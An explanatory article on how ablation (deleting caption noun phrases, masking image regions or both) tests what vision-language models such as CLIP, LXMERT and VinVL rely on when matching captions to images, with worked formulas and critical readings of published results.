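# Removing noun phrases and masking image regions to test what vision-language models rely on when matching captions to images

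## How a model scores a caption against an image, and what removing part of the input can show

Vision-language models are neural networks that process images together with text. Many of them can produce a matching score, a single number that rates how well a whole sentence describes a whole picture. Image search depends on such scores, and researchers also use them to grade captions written by other programs.

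Suppose a model gives a high score to a photograph of a man on a motorcycle paired with the caption "A man rides a motorcycle on a road". We can't tell from the score alone which words or which parts of the photograph produced it. The word "motorcycle" may have raised the score a lot because there is a motorcycle in the picture. But the model may also have matched tarmac and grass to a sentence about a road, in which case the score would have been nearly the same without the motorcycle. To find out, an experimenter can use ablation, which means removing a phrase from the caption, hiding part of the picture, or doing both, then running the model again and comparing the scores.

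### Two ways of computing the score

A contrastive encoder handles the image and the caption separately and compares them only at the end. The best-known example is OpenAI's CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. If u is the vector of the caption and v the vector of the image, the matching score is the cosine of the angle between them:

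cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by their lengths means that only their directions affect the result. Training on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web raised the cosine of matching pairs and lowered the cosine of mismatched ones.

A cosine can range from −1 to 1, but CLIP uses only a small part of that range. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), who turned CLIP into a metric for grading captions in *CLIPScore*, never observed a negative value and generally found values between roughly 0 and 0.4. Their metric multiplies the cosine by 2.5 to stretch it over the range from 0 to 1. A drop of 0.04 after an ablation is therefore about a tenth of the range that CLIP covers.

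A cross-encoder processes image and text together. In *LXMERT* (2019), by Tan and Bansal, an object detector first picks out 36 objects in the image and describes each by its visual features and its position. Words and objects pass through separate layers, and then through five shared layers in which each word can draw on every object and each object on every word. A classifier at the end estimates whether the sentence and the image match. To train it, Tan and Bansal replaced half of the sentences with sentences from other images. Lu, Batra and colleagues (2019), in *ViLBERT*, likewise kept two streams that exchange information. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *UNITER*, instead sent image regions and words through one network from the start. An extra token in UNITER's input collects information about the pair as a whole, and a final layer turns it into a raw value z. The sigmoid function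 then squeezes z into a match probability between 0 and 1:

match probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The classifier that produces the match probability learned to tell true captions from randomly chosen ones, in which almost every noun is usually wrong. A model could do well at that task by checking one or two prominent words and ignoring the rest, so a match probability of 0.9 does not mean that nine tenths of the caption is correct. This is a good reason to test what the model relies on.

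Both designs remain in use. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba released one of each in *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker*. The embedding model scores by cosine, and the cross-encoder scores by how probable "yes" is as its next word, compared with "no". *MIPR* (2026), a benchmark for product search, gives the formula for the cross-encoder, which is the same sigmoid with z replaced by the raw value for "yes" minus the raw value for "no". Models that generate text can also serve as scorers. In *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) ask a model whether the image shows what the caption describes and take the probability of the answer "Yes" as the score.

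The effect of an ablation inside the model depends on the model's design. CLIP computes the image vector without access to the caption, so deleting a phrase changes the score only by changing the caption vector. In a cross-encoder, the deletion also changes how the model processes the image regions, because that processing uses the caption's words. The remaining words may then partly compensate for the deleted ones, so a small change in a cross-encoder's score is a little harder to interpret than a small change in CLIP's.

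### Removing a phrase, hiding a region, or both

The motorcycle caption is shortened from an example in *What Vision-Language Models 'See' when they See Scenes* (2021), by Cafagna, van Deemter and Gatt. The caption mentions three entities (people or things), each with its own noun phrase: "a man", "a motorcycle" and "a road".

Textual ablation removes one or more of these phrases while the image stays the same. Without "a motorcycle" the caption becomes "A man rides a road"; the preposition "on" has gone as well. Without "a man" it becomes "a motorcycle on a road", because the verb has lost its subject and has to go too. So even a careful deletion tends to take out more than the entity, and what remains may mean something odd. Some experimenters keep the length constant by putting a placeholder, a mask token, where each removed word stood. Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021) do this in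 *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?*

Visual ablation leaves the caption unchanged and hides the region of the image that shows the entity. This is harder to do cleanly than deleting words from a caption because, as Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, pixels can't simply be removed from an image and have to be replaced with something. The replacement may be grey or black pixels, noise, a blurred copy of the region, or, for models that take a list of detected objects, an average vector in place of the object's own. Models that cut the image into patches can instead drop the patches altogether. The region is usually a rectangle, so hiding a motorcycle will also hide the rider's legs and a strip of road.

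Combining the two kinds of ablation gives four conditions, which Cafagna and colleagues applied to CLIP. For the motorcycle they look like this:

| Condition | Caption | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | A man rides a motorcycle on a road | Complete |
| Phrase removed | A man rides a road | Complete |
| Region hidden | A man rides a motorcycle on a road | Motorcycle covered |
| Both | A man rides a road | Motorcycle covered |

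Comparing the complete pair with the covered image shows how much the region contributes to the score when the caption mentions the motorcycle. Comparing "phrase removed" with "both" shows the effect of covering the same region when the caption doesn't mention it. If the score drops by as much in the second comparison, the drop doesn't come from losing a match for the phrase. The region may have made the road easier to recognize, or the grey rectangle itself may have lowered the score. If the score drops only when the caption contains the phrase, that suggests an interaction, where part of the score depends on the phrase and region being present together. Distinguishing these cases requires both removing the phrase and covering the region.

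In the "region hidden" condition, the caption names something the picture no longer shows. A model that checks the phrase against the picture should therefore give a higher score in the "both" condition, where the phrase is also removed, even though the caption is shorter and clumsier.

### What a change proves, and what no change proves

Researchers used removal to explain models well before anyone applied it to captions. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, count 26 methods built on it. They trace the reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two situations that differ in one circumstance and attributes the difference in outcome to that circumstance. They describe each method as making three choices: how to remove a feature, which model behaviour to measure, and how to summarize each feature's influence. For caption matching, this means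 choosing what to put in place of the removed content, which output to measure, and whether to report single removals or an average over many.

Frank and colleagues reason that removing an input should change a model's output if the model relies on that input, and should have no effect if the model has not learned to use it. If the score stays the same when the motorcycle is removed, that is evidence against the claim that the model uses the motorcycle.

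The test is informative only if the motorcycle is really gone. Information about a removed entity can survive in the rest of the input, which is known as leakage. A helmet, a shadow on the tarmac or a handlebar sticking out of the grey rectangle may be enough for a model to infer what was there. A second motorcycle in the background would have much the same effect. Less obviously, as Frank and colleagues point out, object detectors often return overlapping regions, so the region labelled as the man may contain half the motorcycle and must be removed too. The text can also leak information, since "rides" and "road" together leave few candidates for the missing noun.

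The sigmoid can also make a change in a cross-encoder look smaller than it is. Suppose hiding the motorcycle lowers the raw value z by 1. If z falls from 5 to 4, the match probability moves from 0.993 to 0.982, and a reader would probably call that no effect. If z falls from 0.5 to −0.5, the probability moves from 0.62 to 0.38. Because z falls by the same amount in both cases, it is the better quantity to compare when it is available.

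It is even less safe to infer from a change in score that the model used the part that was removed, because removing it can change the score for other reasons. Covering the motorcycle might lower the score of any caption, including "A cat sleeps on a sofa", in which case the drop doesn't show whether the model used the motorcycle. An experimenter can check for this by scoring an unrelated caption on the same masked image, or by placing a rectangle of the same size elsewhere in the image.

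Covert and colleagues also warn that when a method fills gaps with whatever the data make likely, a feature the model does not use may appear important. For example, a model might respond only to helmets. If a generator completes a picture that contains only a motorcycle, it will add helmets more often than if it had started from an empty picture. The average score will rise, so the motorcycle will appear important even though the model does not respond to it.

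### A score and a preference

Many experiments give the model two captions for the same image and report how it divides 100 percent between them, rather than the matching score itself. A caption's share is the model's preference for it, and this can move in a different direction from the caption's score.

CLIP first multiplies each cosine by a scaling factor. On the code page for OpenAI's *CLIP*, the company gives the model's output as cosine similarities "times 100". An operation called softmax then raises the number e to the power of each scaled cosine and divides by the total, so that the shares add up to 1. With two captions whose cosines are s₁ and s₂, the preference for caption 1 is

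exp(100 s₁) / (exp(100 s₁) + exp(100 s₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−100 (s₁ − s₂)))

The right-hand side contains only the gap between the cosines. How high they are makes no difference.

The following numbers are invented but lie within the range Hessel and colleagues observed. Caption 1 is "A man rides a motorcycle on a road" and caption 2 is "The picture shows a country road". The experimenter scores both captions against the complete photograph, then again after masking the motorcycle.

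| | Cosine, caption 1 | Cosine, caption 2 | Gap | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete image | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 73 / 27 |
| Motorcycle masked | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 88 / 12 |

After the motorcycle is removed from the image, the motorcycle caption's score falls from 0.26 to 0.22, which means the model now rates it a worse match. The preference for that caption still rises from 73 to 88 percent, because the competing caption's score falls slightly further, from 0.25 to 0.20. The rise reflects only the change in the gap between the two scores, from 0.01 to 0.02.

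If a grey rectangle lowers every caption's cosine by the same amount, the loss cancels out and the preference doesn't change, which removes one source of error. But the preference doesn't show how well either caption fits, because the two percentages add up to 100 even when both captions fit badly.

Converting cosine similarities to percentages also exaggerates small gaps. In OpenAI's sample code, the model compares one image with the labels "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat", and gives "a diagram" 99.3 percent. Calculating back from the percentages shows that the cosine similarity for "a diagram" was only about 0.055 higher than for "a dog".

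The factor of 100 also varies between models. The 60 CLIP-style models in the main grid of *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) ended their training with factors between 57 and 92. With a factor of 57, the cosines in the table would give preferences of 64/36 before masking and 76/24 after. Preferences from two models are therefore not directly comparable, and a study that reports preferences should ideally report the cosines too.

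### Rival explanations of a change

Whichever measure an experimenter reports, at least four things besides the loss of the entity could have changed it. The first is grammar. The ablated captions listed by Cafagna and colleagues include "a motorcycle a grassy, hilly area", and a model may give such a string a low score because it is badly formed. The second is caption length, since every deletion leaves a shorter and less informative text, which may affect the score whichever phrase was deleted. The third is object size. Masking a motorcycle that fills the foreground covers much more of the image than masking one on the horizon, so a larger drop for the near motorcycle may only reflect the area lost. The fourth is the mask itself. A grey rectangle is new visual content, unlike most of the model's training images, and the model may respond to the rectangle as well as to the absence of what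 it covers. Jain and colleagues call this effect missingness bias.

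## CLIP and scene captions: removing the objects from the text, the image or both

A photograph of a baseball game can have an object caption, which names people and things in it ("a baseball player getting ready to swing"), or a scene caption, which names only the kind of place ("The picture is shot in a baseball field"). People who read the scene caption will expect players, even though it mentions none. Cafagna and colleagues wanted to know whether CLIP also relies on this link between a scene and its typical objects. CLIP might use the players, bats and uniforms to match "in a baseball field" to the photograph, or a large green field with a crowd behind it might be enough.

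### Which models could match both kinds of caption

The experiments use two image collections in which every picture has both an object caption and a scene caption. The smaller one, HL1K, has 1,000 photographs from COCO, a standard set of captioned everyday images, and each photograph shows at least one person. The COCO captions serve as the object captions. Crowd workers wrote the scene captions by answering the question "Where is the picture taken?"

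The larger collection has 19,733 images from ADE20K, a dataset that labels both scenes and objects. The scene captions are templates filled in with the scene label, such as "this is a kitchen". The object captions come from Localized Narratives, for which annotators described each image aloud, object by object, while moving a mouse over it. The transcripts are long and include the speakers' hesitations.

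Before removing anything, Cafagna and colleagues tested whether CLIP, LXMERT and VisualBERT could tell an image's own caption from one drawn at random. VisualBERT is a cross-encoder that, like UNITER, processes words and image regions in a single network. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

| Accuracy in percent | LXMERT | VisualBERT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object captions: ADE20K images, Localized Narratives | 28.4 | 39.0 | 96.8 |
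| Object captions: COCO images, Localized Narratives | 59.1 | 65.2 | 98.7 |
| Object captions: COCO images, COCO captions | 79.3 | 64.4 | 99.1 |
| Scene captions: ADE20K templates | 58.0 | 17.3 | 97.6 |
| Scene captions: HL1K | 45.5 | 55.3 | 91.5 |

Some of these figures are far below the roughly 50 percent that a model would score by guessing. VisualBERT's 17.3 percent therefore means that something in the template captions pushed it towards the wrong answer. Cafagna and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the style of the captions. VisualBERT was trained on about 330,000 image-caption pairs, all with COCO captions, while CLIP was trained on more than a thousand times as many, with captions of many kinds. LXMERT's 79.3 percent is also lower than expected on captions from its own training data. Cafagna suggests in his doctoral thesis, *Visually Grounded Language Generation*, that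 LXMERT lost some of its ability to match captions during its last ten rounds of training, which were on question answering.

CLIP stayed above 90 percent throughout. It can't have memorized the HL1K scene captions, because crowd workers wrote them after its release. But the test is easy, because a random caption usually names a very different place. The 91.5 percent result shows that CLIP can tell a baseball field from a kitchen, but not whether it can tell a baseball field from a football pitch.

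### Deleting noun phrases from the object caption

For the ablations, Cafagna and colleagues tested whether CLIP preferred an image's object caption or its scene caption. They then altered the object caption, the image or both, but never the scene caption.

The researchers used spaCy, a library for analysing sentences, to find the noun phrases in each object caption. They then made a version of the caption for every possible combination of removed phrases, always removing at least one and keeping at least one. They also removed any verb that lost its subject. A caption with n noun phrases has 2ⁿ − 2 versions, so "A man rides a motorcycle on a road through a grassy, hilly area", which has four, gives 14. Each phrase is missing from exactly half of the versions, so an average over all of them describes a caption that has lost roughly half its content and doesn't show which phrase mattered.

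This produced 10,027 shortened captions for HL1K and about 205,000 for ADE20K, or roughly ten per original caption in both cases. Ten is reasonable for a typical COCO caption, which has three or four noun phrases, but surprisingly low for the Localized Narratives transcripts used with ADE20K. A transcript with seven noun phrases, which is not unusual, would give 126 versions, so the ADE20K experiment probably didn't cover every subset of noun phrases.

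As phrases were removed from the object caption, CLIP's preference shifted towards the scene caption. Cafagna and colleagues took this as a sign that CLIP uses visual information to match the scene caption, but that conclusion doesn't follow from this condition. The image and the scene caption stayed the same, so the cosine between them did not change. The whole shift must come from the object caption, which matched the image less well without some of its nouns. This is useful to know about object captions, but it can't show how CLIP matches a scene caption such as "in a baseball field" to an image.

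### Whether broken grammar explains the shift

Even the conclusion about object captions holds only if the change came from removing the nouns and not from the bad grammar this can produce. Some shortened captions are ungrammatical, and others, such as "A man rides a grassy, hilly area", are well formed but make no sense. To check whether bad grammar had lowered CLIP's scores, Cafagna and colleagues rated the grammaticality of each shortened caption and correlated these ratings with the probabilities CLIP assigned to the captions. The correlation of r = 0.1 is statistically significant with thousands of captions (p < 0.01), but it accounts for only 1 percent of the variance. They concluded that grammar had not affected the results.

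The score comes from GRUEN, a metric that Zhu and Bhat (2020), in *GRUEN for Evaluating Linguistic Quality of Generated Text*, designed for rating machine-written text. GRUEN also rates repetition, focus and coherence, but Cafagna and colleagues used only its grammaticality part. That part relies on BERT, a language model that predicts a hidden word from the words around it. For a sentence with words w₁ to wₖ, BERT hides each word in turn and the metric adds up the log probabilities of the correct words:

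l = log p(w₁ | all other words) + … + log p(wₖ | all other words)

Zhu and Bhat trained a second version of BERT on 10,657 sentences that linguists had labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. This model gives each sentence an acceptability score g. The grammaticality score of a text is the average of l + g over its sentences.

The observed correlation of r = 0.1 may understate the true one, because the metric is fairly noisy. On 2,086 automatic summaries of news articles, GRUEN as a whole correlated with human ratings of grammar at 0.43 (by rank) and 0.40 (linearly). If the grammaticality part does about as well on captions, and if its errors are unrelated to CLIP's behaviour, the true correlation would be about 0.1 / 0.43, or 0.23, which is weak but not negligible.

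Caption length also confounds the score l. Because l is a sum of log probabilities, which are negative, every additional word lowers it. Deleting a phrase may lower the score by damaging the grammar, but it also raises the score by shortening the caption. These effects partly cancel, so an ungrammatical short caption may score no worse than the intact long one.

The bigger problem is that the correlation pools all captions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that breaking the grammar of one caption lowers CLIP's preference for it from 90 to 84 percent, and breaking the grammar of another lowers it from 10 to 4. Both captions lose six points, yet the correlation between grammar and preference over the four values is only about 0.07, because the difference between the two images is much larger than the effect of grammar. Comparing versions of the same caption would be a much better test. GRUEN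 scores could be used for this too, for instance to compare two deletions that remove the same number of words but leave one caption well-formed and the other broken.

Go, Lee and Choi (2026), in *What Does the Caption Really Say?*, kept the form of the sentence fixed by replacing the main noun of a phrase with a nonsense word that had the same number of tokens, capitalization and plural ending. Across 100,000 such replacements, the matching score from CLIP ViT-B/16, one of the original CLIP models, fell by 0.0227 on average. The score fell by 0.0177 when the replacement was a real word from the same category, and by 0.0257 when it was a real word from another category. With CLIP's scaling factor of 100, a fall of 0.0227 is enough to turn an even preference between two captions into about 9 to 91.

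So nouns matter to CLIP even when grammar and length stay the same, which makes the reading of the 2021 textual ablation more plausible. Go and colleagues caution that a fall in the score shows that the score is sensitive to the noun, but not that CLIP found the corresponding thing in the image.

### Covering the objects in the image

The visual ablation addresses the original question more directly, because it changes the image that the scene caption has to match. An object detector trained on COCO drew a labelled box around each object it found. To find the objects that the caption mentions, Cafagna and colleagues converted each label and each noun in the caption into a word vector, using published FastText vectors, and counted a label and a noun as a match if the cosine between their vectors was at least 0.7. They chose that threshold because it produced the most correct matches on a sample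 of the data. They then covered the boxes of all matching objects with grey.

Word vectors match caption nouns to detected objects only roughly. They place words close together if the words occur in similar contexts, so a detected fork could count as the spoon in the caption. The detector also finds only objects in COCO's categories, which include people, vehicles and furniture but not sky or walls. Much of what a Localized Narrative describes would therefore have remained visible after masking.

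These are the preferences for the object caption with nothing removed and with the objects covered. The scene caption receives the rest.

| Preference for the object caption | ADE20K | HL1K |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 55.6% | 95.7% |
| Objects covered | 74.9% | 71.2% |

Covering the objects raised CLIP's preference for object captions by 19.3 points on ADE20K but lowered it by 24.5 points on HL1K, where it hurt the caption that names the objects more than the caption that names the place. Cafagna and colleagues describe the effect as a rise. They infer that CLIP matches scene captions through the objects it can see, so hiding those objects hurts the scene caption. The thesis repeats this description without mentioning the fall on HL1K.

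The two rows of the table are also based on different sets of images. Cafagna and colleagues left out images in which the detector found nothing to cover, which reduced HL1K from 1,000 images to 625 and ADE20K from 19,733 to 10,788. Images with recognizable objects might have favoured object captions even without the grey boxes, in which case some of the difference between the rows would not be due to the boxes.

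If the first row averages over all images equally, leaving out images without detected objects can explain little of the fall on HL1K. Even if the 375 omitted images all had a preference of 100 percent for the object caption, the remaining 625 must have started from at least 93.1 percent to give an overall average of 95.7, so almost all of the fall to 71.2 percent is real. On ADE20K, however, the omission could explain the whole rise from 55.6 to 74.9 percent. The covering would have had no effect if the images with detected objects started at 74.9 percent and the others at about 32 percent, which also gives an average of 55.6. This is plausible because images without detectable objects will include many landscapes and empty buildings, for which a caption such as "this is a forest" should do relatively well.

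The loss of some images could therefore explain the rise that supports the published interpretation, but not the fall that contradicts it. Scoring the same 10,788 images with and without the grey boxes would show whether it explains the rise.

If both changes are real, the collections likely differ because covering objects affects more of a COCO caption than of a Localized Narrative. Every HL1K image shows a person, people are easy to detect, and COCO captions tend to begin with them. Covering the man in a kitchen removes the subject of "a man in a chef's hat chopping food" but leaves the cupboards that make the place a kitchen. A Localized Narrative mentions many more things, most of which stay visible, so its score should fall less. This conjecture would explain the table without any special link between objects and scene captions, but testing it would require the cosines themselves.

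The fourth condition, with phrases deleted and objects covered, can't isolate an interaction between word and region here. That would require comparing all four conditions on the same images with the same deletions, but HL1K has 10,027 examples with phrases deleted and only 625 with both changes. For ADE20K, the published counts are 10,788 examples with objects covered and 1,078 with both changes. The second count is probably 10,788 with a digit missing, since HL1K has the same number of examples in these two conditions.

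### Hiding the objects most typical of a scene

A person in a kitchen says little about the room, whereas an oven nearly gives it away. Cafagna and colleagues measured this with P(s|e), the probability that an image shows scene s given that it contains entity e. Estimated from counts, it is

P(s|e) = images of scene s that contain e / all images that contain e

If 80 of 100 images with an oven show kitchens, the oven's value for kitchens is 0.8. A person may appear in nearly every kitchen photograph and still have a low value, because people appear in many other scenes too. The measure picks out objects that are diagnostic of a scene, which may not be the objects most often found there.

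They then covered the one, two or three entities with the highest values for the scene and compared how strongly CLIP preferred the scene caption. If CLIP recognizes a kitchen by its contents, covering the oven, then also the refrigerator, and then the sink should have a growing effect. The number of covered entities did affect CLIP's preference (F(2,156) = 4.25 in an analysis of variance).

The two degrees of freedom correspond to 159 averages in three groups, with three averages for each of the 53 scene types (out of 174) that the analysis included. The p-value is about 0.016, and the number of covered entities explains about 5 percent of the variance in the averages. The analysis treats the three averages for a scene type as if they came from unrelated scenes. Comparing the averages within each scene type would probably have been more sensitive, since it would have removed the large differences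 between scene types.

This is better evidence for the claim about scene captions than the main table, because it tests the objects that should matter. But three grey boxes cover more of an image than one, and the larger grey area could by itself change how well "in a kitchen" fits. Covering the same number of less typical objects, with boxes of about the same size, would show whether the change comes from the missing objects or from the grey area.

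### One word against one word

With nothing removed, CLIP preferred the object caption in both collections, overwhelmingly on HL1K. This might be because the object captions contain more information. "A man rides a motorcycle on a road through a grassy, hilly area" gives CLIP several things to match, compared with one for "on a road". Cafagna and colleagues therefore reduced each caption to a single word, comparing the name of a scene with the name of an entity in the image. CLIP then favored the scene labels, at 63 percent.

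The preference for object captions thus seems to come largely from their greater detail, and CLIP has no general bias towards naming objects over places. An object's prominence also matters. In Cafagna's examples, "knife" scores higher than "kitchen" when the knife is in the foreground, but "kitchen" scores higher than "bowl" when the bowl is inconspicuous. "Person" scores higher than "resort" in a picture full of people, but the scene label scores higher when the snowboarders are in the background.

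This result makes the textual ablation harder to interpret. Deleting phrases makes the object caption both less detailed and less specific to the picture, and one would expect the loss of detail alone to cause a shift towards the scene caption.

### Removing objects from a model that writes captions

A year later, *Understanding Cross-modal Interactions in V&L Models that Generate Scene Descriptions* (Cafagna, van Deemter and Gatt, 2022) applied a similar test to VinVL, a leading captioning model at the time. VinVL writes a caption from an object detector's list of image regions and a list of object labels. The original model writes object captions. Cafagna and colleagues trained a second version to write scene captions, using 11,999 COCO images for which crowd workers had again said where the picture was taken. They could then remove the same objects from the input of both versions and see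 whether the captions changed.

To choose the objects, they used pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a scene and an object occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(s, e) = log [P(s, e) / (P(s) P(e))] = log [P(s|e) / P(s)]

The second form shows that for any one scene, ranking objects by PMI gives the same order as ranking them by P(s|e), so the two studies use the same notion of typicality. The top objects for a road were number plates, traffic signs and traffic lights. For a restaurant, they were french fries, forks and submarine sandwiches. As the sandwiches illustrate, a rare object can rank very high if it appears almost exclusively in one kind of scene.

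Cafagna and colleagues removed the top one, two or three objects by replacing their labels and regions with a padding token, a filler that carries no content. They could use only images that contained the objects to be removed, which left 469 test images for one object, 274 for two and 170 for three. After the removal, the original model changed its object captions 41 percent of the time, while the version that wrote scene captions changed its scene captions 13 percent of the time.

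Most of the captions changed only slightly. Removing the kitchen appliances, countertop and cabinetry from one image changed "in a kitchen" to "in the kitchen" in its caption. Removing a jacket, a tree and footwear from another changed a ski resort to a snowfield, and removing a sports uniform, a man and a boy from a third changed a baseball field to a "ground". The last two captions are vaguer but still broadly correct.

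Cafagna and colleagues also trained a separate classifier to identify the type of scene from the model's internal vectors, using 1,426 images of eight scene types. For the version of the model that wrote scene captions, the classifier's overall score only fell from 0.99 to 0.98, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the typical objects were missing. When each type of scene counted equally, the score fell from 0.96 to 0.88, so performance dropped more on the rarer scenes.

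This version of the model also directed much of its attention, the weight it gives to each part of the input, to objects that are common in the scene. For roads, the three objects with the most attention were the three most frequent ones. Despite this attention, the ablation suggests that the captions mostly didn't depend on those objects, or at least that the rest of the image could take their place.

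The gap between 41 and 13 percent probably overstates the difference in robustness. An object caption is likely to name the removed object. Even a trivial change of wording counted, and object captions have more words that could change, whereas scene captions follow a few fixed patterns. Some information about the removed objects must also have survived. The procedure for linking labels to regions covered only 74 percent of them, and a region without a label stayed in the input even if it showed part of a removed object. Cafagna and colleagues also point out that the detector takes in a wide area around each object, so the vector for a countertop may contain information about the oven beside it.

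The results for CLIP and VinVL are less contradictory than they may look. A model can rely on objects to match scene captions and still be little affected when some are removed, provided that the remaining objects can substitute for them. A kitchen, for example, has dozens of recognizable parts, and a model that uses all of them can still do well without three.

### What newer models do with a single object

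These findings are about models from 2021 and 2022. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the CLIP experiment on a newer encoder, so it is unknown whether the pattern holds for current embedding models. Two recent studies address closely related questions in models that generate text.

Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026), in *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models*, kept one object in each image and replaced everything else with grey. They then asked LLaVA 1.5 and InternVL3.5 to choose the scene from eight options. The models were right 96.2 and 97.0 percent of the time with the complete image, and 58.6 and 53.4 percent with one object, where guessing would give 12.5 percent. Many of the wrong answers were scenes in which the object also occurs, and counting these as correct raised the single-object figures to 85.5 and 84.7 percent.

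P(s|e) was again the best predictor of success. An increase of one standard deviation in P(s|e) roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer in both models, with the object's size and its frequency in the scene held constant. Size had a separate effect, which supports the worry about grey areas in the CLIP experiment. This analysis covers 2,392 objects, so it is much firmer evidence that typical objects carry information about scenes than the analysis of 53 scene types. It shows that an object can be enough for a model to name the scene, but it doesn't show that the model needs the object when everything else is visible, and the VinVL results suggest that it often doesn't.

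Vilas and colleagues also gave the models the object's name, with an uninformative average in place of the image. Under the more lenient scoring, accuracy was then 90 percent for LLaVA and 95 percent for InternVL, higher than with the picture of the object. The models can therefore link an oven to a kitchen from language alone, so a model that names the right scene may have recognized the oven and inferred the kitchen without using any other visual information.

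Models also appear to use the scene to identify objects. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether several newer models could name an object in a marked part of an image. In some images, the researchers replaced the original object with one that suited the scene less well. They then added visual noise to the object, its surroundings or both. Without noise, the models correctly named objects that belonged in the scene about 80 percent of the time, and the replacements about 40 to 50 percent of the time. With moderate noise over the object, accuracy fell to about 50 percent for objects that belonged and almost zero for the replacements. The replacements were harder to name even without noise, but the difference still suggests that a model can identify a barely visible laptop from the office around it.

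Covering an object with a grey box doesn't stop the surrounding scene from leaking information about it. A bat hidden in a photograph of a baseball game is still easy to guess from the field, so a caption that mentions the bat may keep some of its score.

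## Hiding the region that a phrase names: tests with human-annotated phrase and region pairs

The CLIP experiment used an automatic procedure to choose the box that showed what a noun named. If such a procedure picks the wrong box, it could cover a spectator instead of the baseball player. The score would then hardly change, and the model would appear not to rely on the player. Frank and colleagues avoided this problem by using captions in which people had linked each phrase to the image region it describes. They also tested whether the image helps a model with the words and vice versa.

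### Predicting what is missing

During training, the models in this test predicted hidden words of a caption from the remaining words and the image, and they predicted what kind of object a hidden region showed. Frank and colleagues used the same tasks to test the models. For a photograph of a girl playing tennis, they hid the phrase that names her and measured how well the model could predict it with more or less of the image available. Then they hid the region showing the girl instead and varied how much of the caption the model could use.

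| The model predicts | Nothing else removed | Matching part removed | Everything removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The words of a phrase | Complete image | Image without the phrase's region | No image |
| The class of a region | Complete caption | Caption without the region's phrase | No caption |

The measure for words is a loss in bits. If the model gives the hidden words w₁ and w₂ the probabilities p(w₁) and p(w₂), based on everything it can still see, then

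loss = −log₂ p(w₁) − log₂ p(w₂)

A word with a probability of 1/4 adds 2 bits, and one with a probability of 1/8 adds 3, so a higher loss means a worse prediction. For regions, the correct answer is itself a list of probabilities. An object detector had given each region a probability P(c) for each of 1,601 classes, and the models learned to reproduce these numbers. Their loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between P and the model's own probabilities Q, which is zero if the two agree:

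KL = sum over all classes c of P(c) · log [P(c) / Q(c)]

Frank and colleagues measured both losses but not the match probability, which all five models had also learned to output. A small change in loss doesn't imply a small change in match probability, because a region can be unnecessary for predicting a word but still essential for checking it. For example, "motorcycle" is easy to guess from "rides" and "road", so hiding the motorcycle may raise the loss only a little. But if the caption says "horse" instead, an accurate match probability depends on what the region shows.

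The loss has an advantage over a matching score because the right answer is known. A rise in the loss always means that the prediction got worse, whereas a lower matching score may be the correct response to an image that no longer fits its caption. CLIP can't be tested this way because it doesn't predict words.

### Why the pairs should come from people

The captions come from Flickr30k Entities, a collection of captioned photographs on which annotators have drawn boxes around the things each caption mentions. Its validation set has 1,000 images with five captions each. A caption contains 2.89 annotated phrases on average, which gives 14,433 phrases to test. Of these, 78 percent have a single box, but a phrase such as "three men" can have several.

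Frank and colleagues also compared the detector's labels with the annotators' nouns, which gives a rough idea of how often automatic matching would fail. For 10,159 of the 14,433 phrases, the noun was also the name of a detector class, but the detector's most probable label agreed with the noun for only 38 percent of these. An experimenter who accepted only exact agreement would therefore find the right region for about 3,900 phrases, or 27 percent of the total. Looser matching with word vectors would recover some of the others, since "woman" is close to "girl", but it could easily pick the wrong woman in a group.

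The models take the detector's own 36 regions as input, not the human-annotated boxes, so the experimenter still has to decide which of those regions show the annotated girl.

### Leakage through overlapping boxes

The detector's boxes overlap, so the girl may also appear in a box around her racket or the whole court, and those boxes have to be hidden too.

The usual measure of how much two boxes overlap is intersection over union. For a target box t and another box r, it is

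IoU = area shared by t and r / area covered by t and r together

Suppose the target measures 10 by 10 pixels and lies inside a box of 100 by 100. They share 100 pixels and together cover 10,000, so the IoU is 0.01. A rule that hides every region with an IoU above 0.5 would leave the large box in place, although it contains the entire target. Frank and colleagues therefore used intersection over target:

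IoT = area shared by t and r / area of t

In the example, the IoT is 100/100, or 1, so the large box is hidden. They hid every region with an IoT of at least 0.5 by replacing its vector with the average vector of the evaluation data. The average resembles the model's usual inputs but carries no information about the particular photograph.

Intersection over target (IoT) can also miss small boxes inside the target. If the girl fills a box of 100 by 100 pixels and the detector has also proposed a 20 by 20 box around her face, the IoT of the face box is 400/10,000, or 0.04, so the face stays visible. This detector's classes include body parts and clothing, so such boxes are probably common. A rule that also hid boxes lying mostly inside the target would fix this.

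When Frank and colleagues lowered the threshold to hide more of these small boxes, hiding the object raised the word loss further, and the object accounted for a larger share of the image's total effect. They ran this check to find out whether leakage was making the object look unimportant, and the result suggests that it was. But a lower threshold also hides more of the surroundings, which would raise the loss even without leakage. Hiding the same number of regions elsewhere in the photograph would have distinguished these two explanations.

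### Results for five models

The test covered ViLBERT, LXMERT, UNITER, VisualBERT and VL-BERT, another model that processes words and regions in a single network. They differ in architecture, but all started from the language model BERT and were trained on the same web captions. Frank and colleagues averaged results over ten training runs of each model.

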